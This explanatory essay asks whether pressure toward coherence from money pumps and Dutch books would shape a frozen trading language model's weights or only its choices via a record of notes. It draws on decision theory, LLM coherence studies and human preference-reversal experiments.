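# Does pressure toward coherence act on an AI system's choices or on its stored beliefs?

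## The claim and the terms it uses

Coherence arguments are results in decision theory and the philosophy of probability that connect inconsistency with avoidable loss. If an agent's preferences are circular, or its degrees of belief violate the rules of probability, someone can offer it a series of trades or bets that it will accept one at a time but that together guarantee a loss. Philosophers developed these arguments with people in mind. They also apply to software that buys and sells, but it is less obvious which part of the software has to be consistent.

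Suppose a user has a language model sell some furniture and find a bicycle while staying within a budget, over several weeks and dozens of separate sessions. The model is frozen, meaning that its developer finished training it before she first used it and nothing in her sessions changes it. At the end of each session, the surrounding software saves notes on what the model bought, the prices it paid and what the user asked for. At the start of the next session, the software gives the model some of those notes.

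The pieces of such a system already exist. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long office marketplace in which Claude models bargained on behalf of 69 employees, each with a budget of $100. The models closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without any employee approving them. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a Claude model ran a small shop and had tools for keeping notes. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that the shop lost money and that employees goaded the model into selling tungsten cubes well below cost. Such a loss is not by itself evidence of incoherence, since a shopkeeper with coherent preferences can still accept a bad price.

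The claim is that the trading system could behave coherently without any change to the model inside it. Its choices over the weeks would fit together as if they came from one consistent set of preferences, because it keeps a reliable record and consults it before each choice. On this view, losses put pressure only on what the system does, and a counterparty who finds nothing to exploit has no reason to care how the system keeps its choices consistent.

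The opposing view is that a record helps only with what somebody wrote down, and that only beliefs trained into the model carry over consistently to everything else. If the notes say that the user sold her car in March, the model will probably retrieve that note when asked about the car. It may not when offered cheap winter tyres, and then it buys tyres for a car she no longer has.

### Weights, context, retrieval and fine-tuning

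A language model is a large neural network, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit in the network affects the others. Training adjusts those numbers over a vast quantity of text to improve the model's predictions. What the model has learned, such as French grammar or the price of used bicycles, is stored in the weights, but not as entries that anyone could look up and edit.

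When the model answers, it draws on its weights and the text it has been given. The context window is the limit on how much text it can process at once. Instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the software adds must all fit inside it, and a fact that appears there is "in context". This limit is the practical reason for keeping notes. In Project Vend, the shop's full history would have been too much to fit in the window, so the model saved information such as current balances and projected cash flow to check later.

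In retrieval, software searches a store outside the model for passages that look relevant to the task and copies them into the context. A note that the search misses has no effect on the answer, however accurate it is. The record is the contents of that store. The memory protocol is how the system writes to the record, searches it, and applies what it finds before making a choice.

Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model, usually on a smaller and more specific set of examples. It changes the weights, so its effects persist into later sessions without any search. But a fact learned this way may not connect with everything else the model has learned. A model might reproduce the sentence "the user sold her car" and still recommend tyres to her. The term "integrated weights" refers to the stronger condition in which the new belief has combined with the model's other knowledge and shapes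 answers to questions that never mention it. How often fine-tuning achieves this is an empirical question.

A model with frozen weights still gives different answers when the text in its context changes, and the case for relying on a record depends entirely on this.

### Preferences and the money pump

For these arguments, a system prefers A to B if it would choose A when both are available and would give up at least a small amount to have A instead of B. An observer can apply this definition to a model by watching what it chooses.

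Now suppose that the trading model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 1 for any swap to something it prefers. It starts with A. A counterparty offers C for A, then B for C, then A for B, and the model pays 1 each time. It ends up with A again but has lost 3, and the counterparty can repeat the same trades.

People can have preferences like these without being stupid. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson opens *Money-Pump Arguments* with a professor whose dean offers him a choice of three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers the higher rank when two contracts are one rank apart, because the difference in pay is small. But he prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship, because that difference is large. Each preference is reasonable enough, but together they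 form a cycle. If he pays $20 for each swap to a contract he prefers, he loses $60 every time he returns to the one he started with.

The professor's course is dominated because he could have kept the first contract and his $60. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* has an example without money. Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, three fewer apples than if she had made no trades. If the trading model made those three swaps in three separate sessions, no single session would contain an obvious mistake.

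The simple money pump works on an agent that treats each offer as the only choice it will ever make, which Gustafsson calls myopic choice. A frozen model without notes is in much the same position from one session to the next. An agent that knows the whole series in advance can refuse partway through, and a decision rule that takes past choices into account can also stop the cycle of trades. Gustafsson therefore requires a money-pump argument to show that an otherwise rational agent would pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew beforehand what choices it would face. He constructs pumps that meet this stricter condition.

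In the trading case, the money belongs to the person the model acts for. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that if a model's choices cycle, a counterparty can use the cycle to extract wealth from that person. The paper also reports that the preferences of the models it studied shift with how the options are presented, so a counterparty who controls the wording of an offer could use it to influence the model's choices.

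Expected utility theory is the standard account of what consistent preferences look like when outcomes are uncertain. It gives each outcome o a number u(o), its utility. The expected utility of an option X is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probability of each outcome if the agent takes X:

EU(X) = Σ p(o | X) × u(o)

The agent prefers X to Y exactly when EU(X) is greater than EU(Y). In Yudkowsky's illustration, an apple is worth 1, an orange 2 and a plum 0.5. Someone offers to trade a coin flip for one apple, and the flip gives 1 orange on heads and 3 plums on tails. The flip is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75, so an agent with those values should take it. Only the relative values matter, so doubling all the numbers would not change any choice. An agent's preferences are coherent if some assignment of utilities fits them. No assignment fits the circular preferences, because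 u(A) would have to be greater than u(B), u(B) greater than u(C), and u(C) greater than u(A).

### Degrees of belief and the Dutch book

A degree of belief is a level of confidence expressed as a number between 0 and 1. For example, Pettigrew (2020) writes in *Dutch Book Arguments* that he is 70% confident that it will rain tomorrow and 0.001% sure that his lottery ticket will win. Dutch book arguments use this number to set a fair price for a bet. An agent with a degree of belief of 0.7 in rain should regard 70 cents as a fair price to buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if it rains.

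Suppose the trading model's degrees of belief in rain and no rain tomorrow are both 0.6, which sum to 1.2. A counterparty sells it a ticket on each outcome at 60 cents, or $1.20 in all. One ticket will pay $1 and the other nothing, so the model loses 20 cents whether or not it rains. If both degrees of belief were 0.4, the counterparty would instead buy both tickets from the model for 80 cents and be certain to collect $1. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* (2020) works through a similar pair of bets and locates the inconsistency in accepting each bet alone but refusing the same bets as a bundle.

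The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* states the general result in terms of the basic axioms of probability: no probability is negative, a logical truth has probability 1, and the probability that either of two incompatible things happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. If an agent's betting prices violate any of these axioms, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss to one side. By a converse theorem, which requires restrictions on the kinds of bets allowed, no set of bets guarantees a loss if the prices obey the axioms.

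Present-day models break the rules of probability. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models for the probability that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges. They asked each question in a separate session with no access to the other questions or answers, which is how a frozen model without a record works. They then computed the largest profit a bettor could guarantee against the stated probabilities. In one especially incoherent set of answers, the model gave 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to the range made up of those two. The two parts sum to 0.7833, so a bettor who buys a $1 ticket on each part and sells one on the combined range makes a little over 3 cents whatever the market does.

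Averaged over 100 combinations of stock and date, the guaranteed profit per unit staked ranged from about 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to about 0.2 for Mistral Small 3.2. Nobody can trade on these answers, so the profits are only a measure of inconsistency. Andrews and Sarkar also warn that coherence is a property of a model's responses, which may or may not reflect anything that should be called belief. A forecaster can also be perfectly coherent but inaccurate, for example by being certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. Among the 15 models, the more coherent ones tended to be more accurate, though the models differed far less in accuracy than in coherence.

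### Three meanings of coherence pressure

None of this shows that an incoherent system will become more coherent. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, addresses that question. It defines coherence pressure, or a "coherence force", as a push on minds toward coherence when all else is equal, but adds that the push may act "for all we know, so weakly as to be often irrelevant". Katja Grace, the page's primary author, offers some evidence for that caveat in a companion essay, *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), where she observes that humans remain incoherent on well-known puzzles after hundreds of thousands of years of exposure to whatever pressure there is. She gives this limited weight because computers have sometimes done quickly what took evolution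 a very long time.

People use the word "pressure" for at least three things, and the dispute about records and weights comes out differently for each.

To say that an agent is "under pressure" to be coherent may mean only that incoherence violates a standard of rationality, whether or not the agent ever loses anything by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why the fault cannot simply be losing money. An incoherent agent may never meet a clever bookmaker, and can refuse to bet if it does. The same faulty prices would also guarantee the agent a profit if someone took the bets in the opposite direction. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who originated the argument, understood incoherence as a kind of inconsistency. Gustafsson likewise uses his money pumps to criticize the structure of an agent's preferences, and grants that the first trade leading to the loss may be rational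 given those preferences. A trading model with cyclic preferences would violate this kind of standard even if it had never lost money.

Selection is a causal process. Developers may keep the versions of a system that waste less, and coherent systems may win business from incoherent ones. Grace lists both as ways coherence arguments could matter in practice, and neither requires the system to notice anything about itself. But someone has to notice the loss or at least be harmed by it. In Project Deal, one model sold a broken folding bicycle for $65 and a weaker model sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38, yet participants rated deals by the two models as equally fair on average. Those losses came from weaker bargaining, and incoherence may be easier to spot, but the result suggests that users are a weak source of selection. When selection does work, it acts on the whole product,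 so a developer who finds that an assistant trades in circles can improve its notes without changing its weights.

The remaining meaning is a motive for self-repair. Grace imagines an assistant that buys a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for one that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. It now pays $6 for a membership whose extra classes it cannot use. If the assistant prefers money to nothing, it has a reason to change the policy that led to this. According to AI Impacts, such a reason changes something only if the agent can detect the inconsistency, the realistic chance of loss is large enough to make the problem a priority, the prospect of loss moves the agent toward coherence, and the agent can alter its own preferences.

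A frozen model has trouble meeting the first and last of these conditions. Without notes, it cannot compare Monday's trade with Thursday's, so it cannot detect a circle that spans several sessions. It also cannot change its weights. If the software permits, it can write down a ranking of A, B and C and consult it next time. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether this alters the model's preferences or only works around them.

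The claim can therefore hold in one sense and fail in another. Suppose the notes stop every circular trade, but the model's choices still cycle without them. The claim then holds for selection as long as the notes can handle the offers that arrive, because there are no losses to select against. The system is still as incoherent as before if we apply a standard of rationality to the model's own preferences, but not if we apply that standard to the choices of the whole system, including the notes.

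## Where the loss from incoherence falls

The case that the pressure acts on choices starts from the fact that an exploiter can take money from the trading model only when it accepts an offer. Merely having circular preferences loses the model nothing, even though the exploiter can decide which swaps to offer, in what order, at what price and in what words.

Suppose the model's degrees of belief in rain and no rain sum to 1.2, but the user has it trade only furniture and bicycles, and nobody offers it bets on the weather. The inconsistency costs the user nothing. On this argument, losses can correct only choices, since every loss comes through some choice. Once counterparties can no longer exploit the model's choices, the pressure is gone, however inconsistent its answers about rain might be.

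The starting point needs a small amendment, because a system can also lose by turning down a good offer, even though nobody collects anything. Turning down an offer is still a choice. It is more doubtful that the inconsistency is harmless, since the user usually can't tell in advance which inconsistencies will stay that way. If she asks the model next month whether to hire a tent for an outdoor sale, its beliefs about rain will matter. It is safer to say that the inconsistency has done no harm so far, and that the value of fixing it depends on which choices are likely to come up.

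Even if we grant the premises, the conclusion does not follow. A baker whose oven thermometer reads too low will lose money on burnt bread. She can replace the thermometer or take every loaf out five minutes early. The loss shows up only in the bread, but we can't tell from that which she will do. Likewise, a loss that arrives through a choice might lead to a change in the choice rule, the notes or the model's beliefs, depending on who responds to it and what they can change.

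### Behaviour that only looks coherent

Grace argues that coherence arguments constrain behaviour in combination with the preferences and beliefs that produce it, so a system whose behaviour looks coherent from outside may still be under pressure. She was answering Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had pointed out that any behaviour maximizes expected utility for some utility function. For example, a creature that lies on the ground and twitches perfectly maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever it in fact does in each situation and 0 to everything else. Similarly, a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then home has spent money to end up where he started, but the airline has not money-pumped him, because he wanted to be in Paris for a while.

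Shah's observation makes it hard to judge coherence from choices alone. The choices of the trading model that paid 3 to get back to A are consistent with a preference for exactly that series of swaps. Judging by choices alone can also make a coherent person look incoherent. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, borrow an example from the economist Amartya Sen about a dinner guest who leaves the last apple in the basket but would take one if there were two. Adding a second apple reverses his choice between an apple and nothing, which violates a standard consistency condition, although he follows the same rule of politeness in both cases. They conclude that nobody can judge whether choices are rational without some theory of the values or strategies behind them.

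For a trading assistant, the user's wishes can serve as the missing standard. In Grace's example, a person refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, but their AI buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday. The AI may be coherent if it values red balls more on Tuesdays, but the two of them together could have done better. She thinks such a mismatch gives the AI's makers much the same reason to reform it as an inconsistency would. Someone who defends the use of a record can therefore measure losses in the user's money without making claims about the model's own preferences.

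Grace's own claim is about what happens inside the system. She imagines two cars parked in driveways, each with a couple inside. One couple is enjoying sitting in the car. The other is stuck because one of them wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are stationary, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settles the argument. A trading model whose circular preferences are restrained only by its notes is somewhat like the second car, because the conflict remains and could affect what the system does later.

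Even so, Grace concedes in a footnote that it is unclear whether an incoherent creature should, by its own standards, want to reform, and she assumes for the sake of argument that it should. She expects any reform to be modest. A creature that will trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is likely to settle on a fixed rate of about twelve rather than come to value the exact sequence of trades it has been making.

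Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected in the discussion of Grace's essay that she had neither explained these inner preferences satisfactorily nor pointed to anyone else who had. Her closest attempt, in another footnote, counts something as a preference if it tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. This defines preferences by behaviour, so Shah's point applies to it too. Ngo compared expected utility to the health points of characters in a game, who die when their points reach zero. Someone could prove theorems about health points, and real people do die when they suffer enough damage, but it would not follow that people have health points.

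Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied that the comparison could support the opposite conclusion. If theorems showed that the best way to prioritize patients was to give each a number of health points, that would be an important discovery for medicine, even without a definition of damage. Ngo accepted this for prioritizing patients, but thought the number would do harm if it guided the design of an artificial liver, which requires knowledge of cells, tissues and metabolic pathways.

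Finding the source of a language model's incoherence requires knowing how the system works inside. A utility function may describe the system's choices well enough to show that it wastes money, but not whether the waste comes from the weights, the notes or the software that retrieves them. Ngo's objection does not show that models lack inner preferences, and a later theory might supply what he asks for. Until one does, the claim that a model is still incoherent inside is hard to test except by changing the situation and watching what the model does. It also remains open whether a stable policy of choosing would itself count as a preference.

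Shah and Grace ended up agreeing more than their essays suggest. Shah explained that he had been arguing against the inference that a system has any goals because it is intelligent. He agreed that the coherence argument makes sense for a system that already has some drive toward outcomes, and neither of them claimed to know how strong the effect would be. He also thought it questionable at best to describe GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, as caring about things. If he was right, GPT-3 had no inner conflict to resolve, and any pressure toward coherence had to come from people who cared about what it did.

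### A fault that needs no bettor

Ramsey saw incoherence as a kind of inconsistency. In a 1926 essay, he observed that if someone's degrees of belief broke the laws of probability, his choices would depend on how another person described the options, and a clever bettor could also exploit him. In the 1980s Brian Skyrms developed this idea, treating the Dutch book as a symptom and the bettor as a dramatic device for exposing an inconsistency that is there anyway. Brad Armendt later described the fault as a divided mind, in which an agent gives two values to the same option.

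The trading model would pay a total of $1.20 for separate tickets on rain and no rain, but it would value the pair at $1 if someone offered it as a single item. The model therefore values the same thing at both $1.20 and $1, whether or not anyone is selling tickets. A rule against buying both tickets would prevent the loss but leave the two valuations unchanged.

David Christensen separated belief from betting still further in the 1990s. He argued that a degree of belief justifies regarding certain odds as fair, even for someone who doesn't care about money and would never bet. If a person's beliefs justify regarding each of several bets as fair, and those bets together guarantee a loss, something is wrong with the beliefs.

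These readings assume that the value of several bets is the sum of their separate values, a premise critics have challenged. Frederic Schick argued in 1986 that a rational agent need not value bets this way, since someone who already holds one ticket may reasonably put a different price on the next. The premise seems safe enough when the stakes are a dollar and the tickets do not affect each other's payoffs, but less safe when the stakes are large compared with what the agent owns.

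To apply any of this to a language model, we need something in the model that counts as a degree of belief. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose a definition. When a model reads some text, it computes a probability for each token, roughly a word, that might come next. Suppose the text asks whether some proposition p is the case. Add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting, such as "yes" and "indeed", and call the total as(p). Do the same for the ways of dissenting and call that ds(p). The model's credence in p, meaning its degree of belief, is then

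cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

If a model assigns probability 0.45 to assent, 0.15 to dissent and the remaining 0.40 to evasive answers, its credence is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 0.75. Counting the evasive answers would make the model appear less confident than it is.

Hofweber and colleagues do not think every language model ought to have coherent credences. A model trained only to predict text is meant to match that text, and internet text contradicts itself, so demanding coherence would conflict with the model's purpose. Many developers then train the model further on human ratings that reward truthful answers, among other things. Hofweber and colleagues argue that this training can give the model's internal states the function of being true, so that they qualify as beliefs and coherence norms apply to them. They admit that the link to truth may be too loose for this, because raters reward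 what they believe to be true.

Their argument that these credences should obey the rules of probability involves no bets. It comes from the philosopher James Joyce, who in 1998 compared credences by their accuracy. One common measure is the Brier score, which takes the distance between each credence and the truth (1 if the proposition is true, 0 if it is false), squares it and adds up the results. Lower scores are better. With credences of 0.6 in both rain and no rain, the score if it rains is

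(1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52

and it is the same if it stays dry. Credences of 0.5 in each would score 0.50 either way. The incoherent credences are therefore less accurate whatever the weather does. Joyce proved that every incoherent set of credences has a coherent rival that beats it like this, which is not generally true of coherent sets.

This contradicts the claim that an inconsistency does no harm if it never affects a choice, provided that we count inaccuracy as a harm. But it gives no reason to expect the model to improve. No one gains from the missing 0.02, and a frozen model cannot revise its weights to lower its score. Hofweber and colleagues also point out that it is hard to tell whether an inconsistent answer is a failure, because the model may be falling short of the coherence norm or may have learned faithfully from inconsistent text.

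It is also not clear that this norm applies to the weights. The probabilities come from inside the model, but the definition concerns how the model would answer a question, and Hofweber and colleagues say that the definition would not work for a model capable of lying. Ngo could reply that answering a question is still behaviour. The probabilities also depend on any text that comes before the question. A note about tomorrow's forecast in the context may change the same frozen model's credence in rain, so a record can change the credences that this norm governs.

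### What happened when experimenters took the money

Psychologists have documented a great deal of incoherence in people. If it regularly cost them money, the evidence should be easy to find. Arkes and colleagues systematically searched the research literature for it. They found 107 articles on money pumps and circular preferences, none of which showed a person losing money repeatedly because of circular choices among three or more options. They also found 200 publications on another consistency condition, the one that Sen's dinner guest violates, and none showed that violating it left people worse off. Finally, they asked a mailing list of about 1,000 researchers for cases in which incoherence had made people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. Respondents suggested ten studies, of which Arkes and colleagues thought only one deserved a closer look.

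Coherence is also an unreliable sign of good judgment. Arkes and colleagues describe a study of 125 academics, almost all economists, who estimated probabilities related to prostate cancer screening. The consistency of their estimates had zero correlation with their accuracy, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. In another study, of more than 800 people, those whose choices violated expected utility theory and consistency over time earned more on average than those whose choices did not. Among the language models that Andrews and Sarkar tested, however, coherence and accuracy did tend to go together.

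Arkes and colleagues caution that a lack of evidence that incoherence causes losses is not evidence that it causes none. Researchers may have thought the losses too obvious to test, or may have found nothing and not published. Also, few people ever meet someone who knows their preferences well enough to design a series of trades against them. A language model that anyone can question thousands of times is more exposed, so the human record may understate its risk.

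An agent also has a practical reason to repair only the inconsistencies its choices expose, since looking for the rest takes much more work. Checking every pair among n beliefs takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 499,500 for 1,000 beliefs.

The searches found four experiments that exploited people's inconsistencies and measured what happened. All four concern preference reversals between a safe bet and a risky one. In a typical pair, the safe bet gives a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1, while the risky bet gives an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50. Both are worth about $3.85 on average. Many people choose to play the safe bet but set a higher minimum selling price for the risky one.

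Suppose a participant chooses a safe bet over a risky one but prices the safe bet at $3 and the risky one at $5. The experimenter sells her the risky bet for $5, swaps it for the safe bet, which she prefers, and buys that back for $3. She now has no bets and $2 less than she started with. She can stop this by changing either her choice or her prices, so the experiments can show which one participants change.

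Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, describes the earliest of them, which Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien published in 1985. Participants went through the same set of choices and prices twice. In one group, the experimenters exploited every reversal at the end of each run, without explaining beforehand how. Average reversals per person in that group fell from 2.42 in the first run to 1.60 in the second, compared with a fall from 1.89 to 1.68 in a group that nobody exploited. Braga concludes that people became less inconsistent after losing money. Arkes and colleagues instead report that exploitation reduced the average cost of a reversal by 39% but did not make reversals less frequent. Participants lost less after the experience on either reading, but on Arkes and colleagues' reading they did so mostly by narrowing the gap between their prices.

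Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, made the exploitation much harder to miss. By Braga's account, participants saw one pair of bets at a time and knew they might have to trade at their stated prices. If their prices conflicted with their choice, the experimenters took them through the losing trades and presented the same pair again, repeating this until the conflict was gone. Of 83 participants, 29 reversed on the first pair, and they stopped after an average of 1.7 rounds of losses. Only 5 reversed on the second pair and none on the third. Participants applied the lesson to new bets, but those bets carried the same threat of exploitation. They could also end the losses by changing either the choice or the prices, so these totals alone do not show which one participants changed.

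Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003) tested both points in *Rationality spillovers*. Shogren, Stamland and colleagues describe the design in more detail in *Valuing Pathogenic Risk*. Over 15 rounds, participants dealt with bets in two settings on a computer, one resembling a market and one not. In three of the four treatments, the program began exploiting reversals in the market setting after the fifth round but never exploited them in the other setting. These three treatments differed in whether the non-market bets were for real money, hypothetical money or hypothetical environmental outcomes. In the fourth treatment, the baseline, the program did not exploit reversals in either setting.

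Without exploitation, participants reversed about 33% of the time throughout. In the exploited setting, according to Arkes and colleagues, the rate halved after three rounds and dropped below 5% after the ninth. It also fell in the setting where reversing cost nothing, to about 20% after 11 rounds and 10% after 15. The effect was also strong for hypothetical money, but weaker for the environmental bets. Participants reversed less often by lowering their prices for the risky bets, and Cherry and colleagues found that the order of their preferences did not change.

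*Rationality Crossovers* (Cherry and Shogren, 2007), the last of the four, also found that discipline in one setting affected behaviour in another. Arkes and colleagues report that after three rounds of exploitation, reversals had disappeared in all but 2 of the study's 54 participants.

Braga describes a 1990 study by Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman that offers a good explanation of why the prices moved and the choices did not. The study used further choices to find the source of 620 reversals. Only 10% involved circular choices. In about two thirds, the participant had priced the risky bet too high, judged by their own choices between that bet and a fixed sum of money. People seem to set a price by starting from the largest amount they could win and not lowering it enough. If so, exploitation corrected the response that was inconsistent with the others. But then we can learn little from the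 experiments about people whose preferences really are circular, who may have no single mistaken price to revise.

Braga suggests that some participants in the 1985 experiment may have priced risky bets low because they feared having to buy them, even though they liked the bets as much as before. The spillover results count against this as a complete explanation, because participants also lowered their prices where nobody could make them buy anything. They may still have been following a habit from the setting where they could be made to buy.

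Market experience has less consistent effects when no one exploits the reversals. Arkes and colleagues cite an auction experiment in which reversals dropped substantially over five repetitions, and another with real money in which they did not diminish over six. In a third, market experience eliminated the usual reversal but made the opposite one more common, in which people choose the risky bet but price the safe one higher.

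In people, then, losses can correct more than the choices that incur them. Losses in one setting changed the prices that participants stated in another, where they had nothing to lose. But those participants remembered the earlier trades and could learn from them. A loss can affect the frozen trading model's later choices only if the software puts something about it in the notes, or if a developer uses it to train the next version.

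## How a record of past choices blocks a money pump

Notes about earlier trades can also stop a loss before it happens, provided they are accurate and the model consults them. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed a rule that requires few notes. An agent that has turned down some option X must never choose anything it likes less than X. To follow the rule, the trading model needs a list of everything it has passed up, including the things it has traded away, and must be able to compare them with what is on offer now.

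Thornley designed the rule for agents whose preferences have gaps in them. It also restrains a trader with circular preferences, though at a price.

### Gaps in preferences

Suppose the user's search for a bicycle turns up a folding one that she could take on the train and a cargo one that would carry her shopping, and the model prefers neither. If the model is indifferent, as most people are between two $10 notes, any small improvement would decide its choice, so it would pick the folding bicycle if that one were $1 cheaper. If it would still have no preference after the discount, it has a preferential gap. Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, where adding a dollar to the egg might not help anyone decide.

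Expected utility theory does not allow gaps, a requirement called completeness, because any two expected utilities are either equal or one is larger. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson argues against circular preferences without assuming completeness, but he relies on it when he argues for the other axioms that expected utility theory needs. If the money pump against gaps fails, those arguments fail too.

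The simplest candidate for such a pump, which the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested in 1997, has two steps. The model has the folding bicycle, A, and someone offers to swap it for the cargo bicycle, B. If the model accepts, the same person offers to swap B for A−, the folding bicycle with a $1 fee. The model prefers A to A−, but it has a gap between B and A and another between B and A−. Its preferences therefore don't rule out either swap, and if it makes both, it has paid $1 for a bicycle it already had.

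The model could also have kept A or stopped at B. Gustafsson calls a pump like this non-forcing and points out that it is a poor scheme for an exploiter, who may only swap one bicycle for another. But a frozen model without notes could still end up with A− by chance. In the session with the second offer, its input includes only B and A−, and it has no preference between them, so it may pick either.

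Under Thornley's rule, the model checks its record of past choices, which shows that it gave up A. Because it prefers A to A−, it refuses A− and keeps B. The refusal doesn't violate any of its preferences, since it never preferred A− to B.

### Why the rule is free when preferences do not circle

Thornley proves that this holds beyond the example. He assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, so that if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it also prefers X to Z. He also assumes that it knows in advance which offers it will get and can use backward induction, which means predicting its later choices and taking them into account when making earlier ones.

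Suppose the agent can take X now or move on to a choice between Y and Z. It will take X if it likes both Y and Z less than X. Suppose it moves on, and the rule then forces it to act against a preference. This could happen only if the rule bars Y, because the agent prefers X to Y, and leaves it with Z, which it likes even less than Y. By transitivity, the agent would then prefer X to Z as well, so it would have taken X instead of moving on. The rule therefore cannot force such a choice, and the same reasoning extends to longer series of choices. Sami Petersen later gave a formal statement of a similar choice rule for agents with incomplete preferences.

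A model that bargains with strangers for several weeks can't be expected to know every offer in advance. Thornley assumes this knowledge because a loss that comes from ignorance does not count against an agent's preferences. But a trader that can always keep what it has does not need the assumption. Suppose the model holds H and does not prefer any option it has passed up to H. This is true at the start, when it has passed up nothing. Someone then offers it O. If the model does not prefer O to H, it can refuse, and there is still no passed-up option that it prefers to H. If it does prefer O, the rule lets it accept, because any passed-up option it preferred to O would, by transitivity, also be one it preferred to H, and there are none. So whatever offers arrive, the model never has to act against a preference, and it never ends up with something it likes less than an option it passed up.

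When the model cannot keep what it has, the rule can forbid every option. Suppose the model passes up the folding bicycle at $100 because it is close to a deal on the cargo bicycle, whose seller then withdraws. The folding bicycle now costs $110, and the rule forbids buying it because the model turned it down at $100. If the user would rather have had the bicycle at $100 than no bicycle, the rule also forbids buying nothing. The sensible course is to ignore the missed price and decide whether the bicycle is worth $110. Thornley's assumptions exclude this case, but a working system would need a default for when the rule forbids everything.

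### The circular trader with a record

The trading model that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A loses 1 in total, instead of 3 per round, if it keeps notes and follows the rule. It again starts with A and pays 1 to swap it for C, which the rule allows because the model has not yet passed up anything. The exploiter then offers B for another 1. The rule forbids this swap because the model gave up A, which it prefers to B, so the model keeps C.

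Even that 1 is arguably not a loss, since the model prefers C to A and got C in exchange. A rule that blocked only the last trade in the cycle would do worse, because the model would pay 2 and stop at B, which it likes less than the A it began with.

But when the model refuses B, it is holding C, and it prefers B to C. The rule therefore makes it act against its own preference at the moment of choice, which the agent with merely incomplete preferences never had to do. Thornley's proof does not apply to this model because it requires transitivity, meaning that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. This model's preferences are circular, so it prefers C to A.

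The protection can also fail if the exploiter repeats the offer of B. The model has now passed up both A and B. It may not take B, because it prefers A, and it may not keep C, because it prefers B. As with the bicycle at $110, the rule forbids both options, so the outcome depends on the default. If the default is to choose the best of what remains, which was right for the bicycle, the model pays for B. The exploiter then offers A, the rule again forbids both options, and the model pays for A. It has lost 3 after all. A default of keeping what it has would stop the pump, but would have left the user without a bicycle.

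### Exploiters who allow for foresight

As Frederic Schick argued in 1986, an agent that knows the whole series of offers can escape the simplest pump without a record. In Gustafsson's step-by-step account, the trader knows that if it held B, it would pay to swap it for A. Swapping C for B would therefore leave it with A, minus all the payments, and it prefers to keep C. So it accepts the first swap and refuses the second, as it would with the record. The trader has to know which offers are still to come to use foresight, but only which ones it has already had to use the record.

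In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Wlodek Rabinowicz designed a money pump that works even on an agent with foresight. The exploiter announces three offers and repeats any that the agent refuses. Refusing the first offer no longer guarantees that the agent keeps what it started with, because it may accept the same offer later. At the last offer, the agent will take whatever it prefers to its current holding. Reasoning backwards, it concludes that accepting each earlier offer is also better, and it ends up paying for what it already had.

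Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, raises a problem with backward induction, which requires the agent to trust that it will choose rationally even in situations it could reach only by choosing irrationally. An agent that has just made two mistakes in a row might reasonably expect a third. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid the problem with a pump in which every choice that backward induction recommends ends the series, so the agent never has to predict what it would do after a mistake.

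Gustafsson's book contains a pump of this kind that works on the circular trader. The trader holds A, and the exploiter first offers to go away for a fee of 1. If the trader refuses, the exploiter offers B for A. If the trader refuses again, the exploiter offers C for A. The trader prefers C to A, so it can see that it would accept the last offer. Refusing B would therefore leave it with C, and it prefers B to C, so it would accept B. Refusing to pay the fee would therefore leave it with B, and it would rather pay 1 and keep A, so it pays. It knew all the offers beforehand and could have kept A for free by refusing every one.

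The rule stops this pump as well. Suppose the trader refuses to pay the fee. It has now turned down A with the fee, which it prefers to B, so it may not take B. It has then turned down B, which it prefers to C, so it may not take C either. It keeps A and pays nothing, and because it can foresee this, it has no reason to pay the fee. The drawback is again that the trader refuses something it prefers. It refuses to swap A for C only because of the offers it has already turned down, whereas in the simplest pump it made the same swap as soon as it had the chance.

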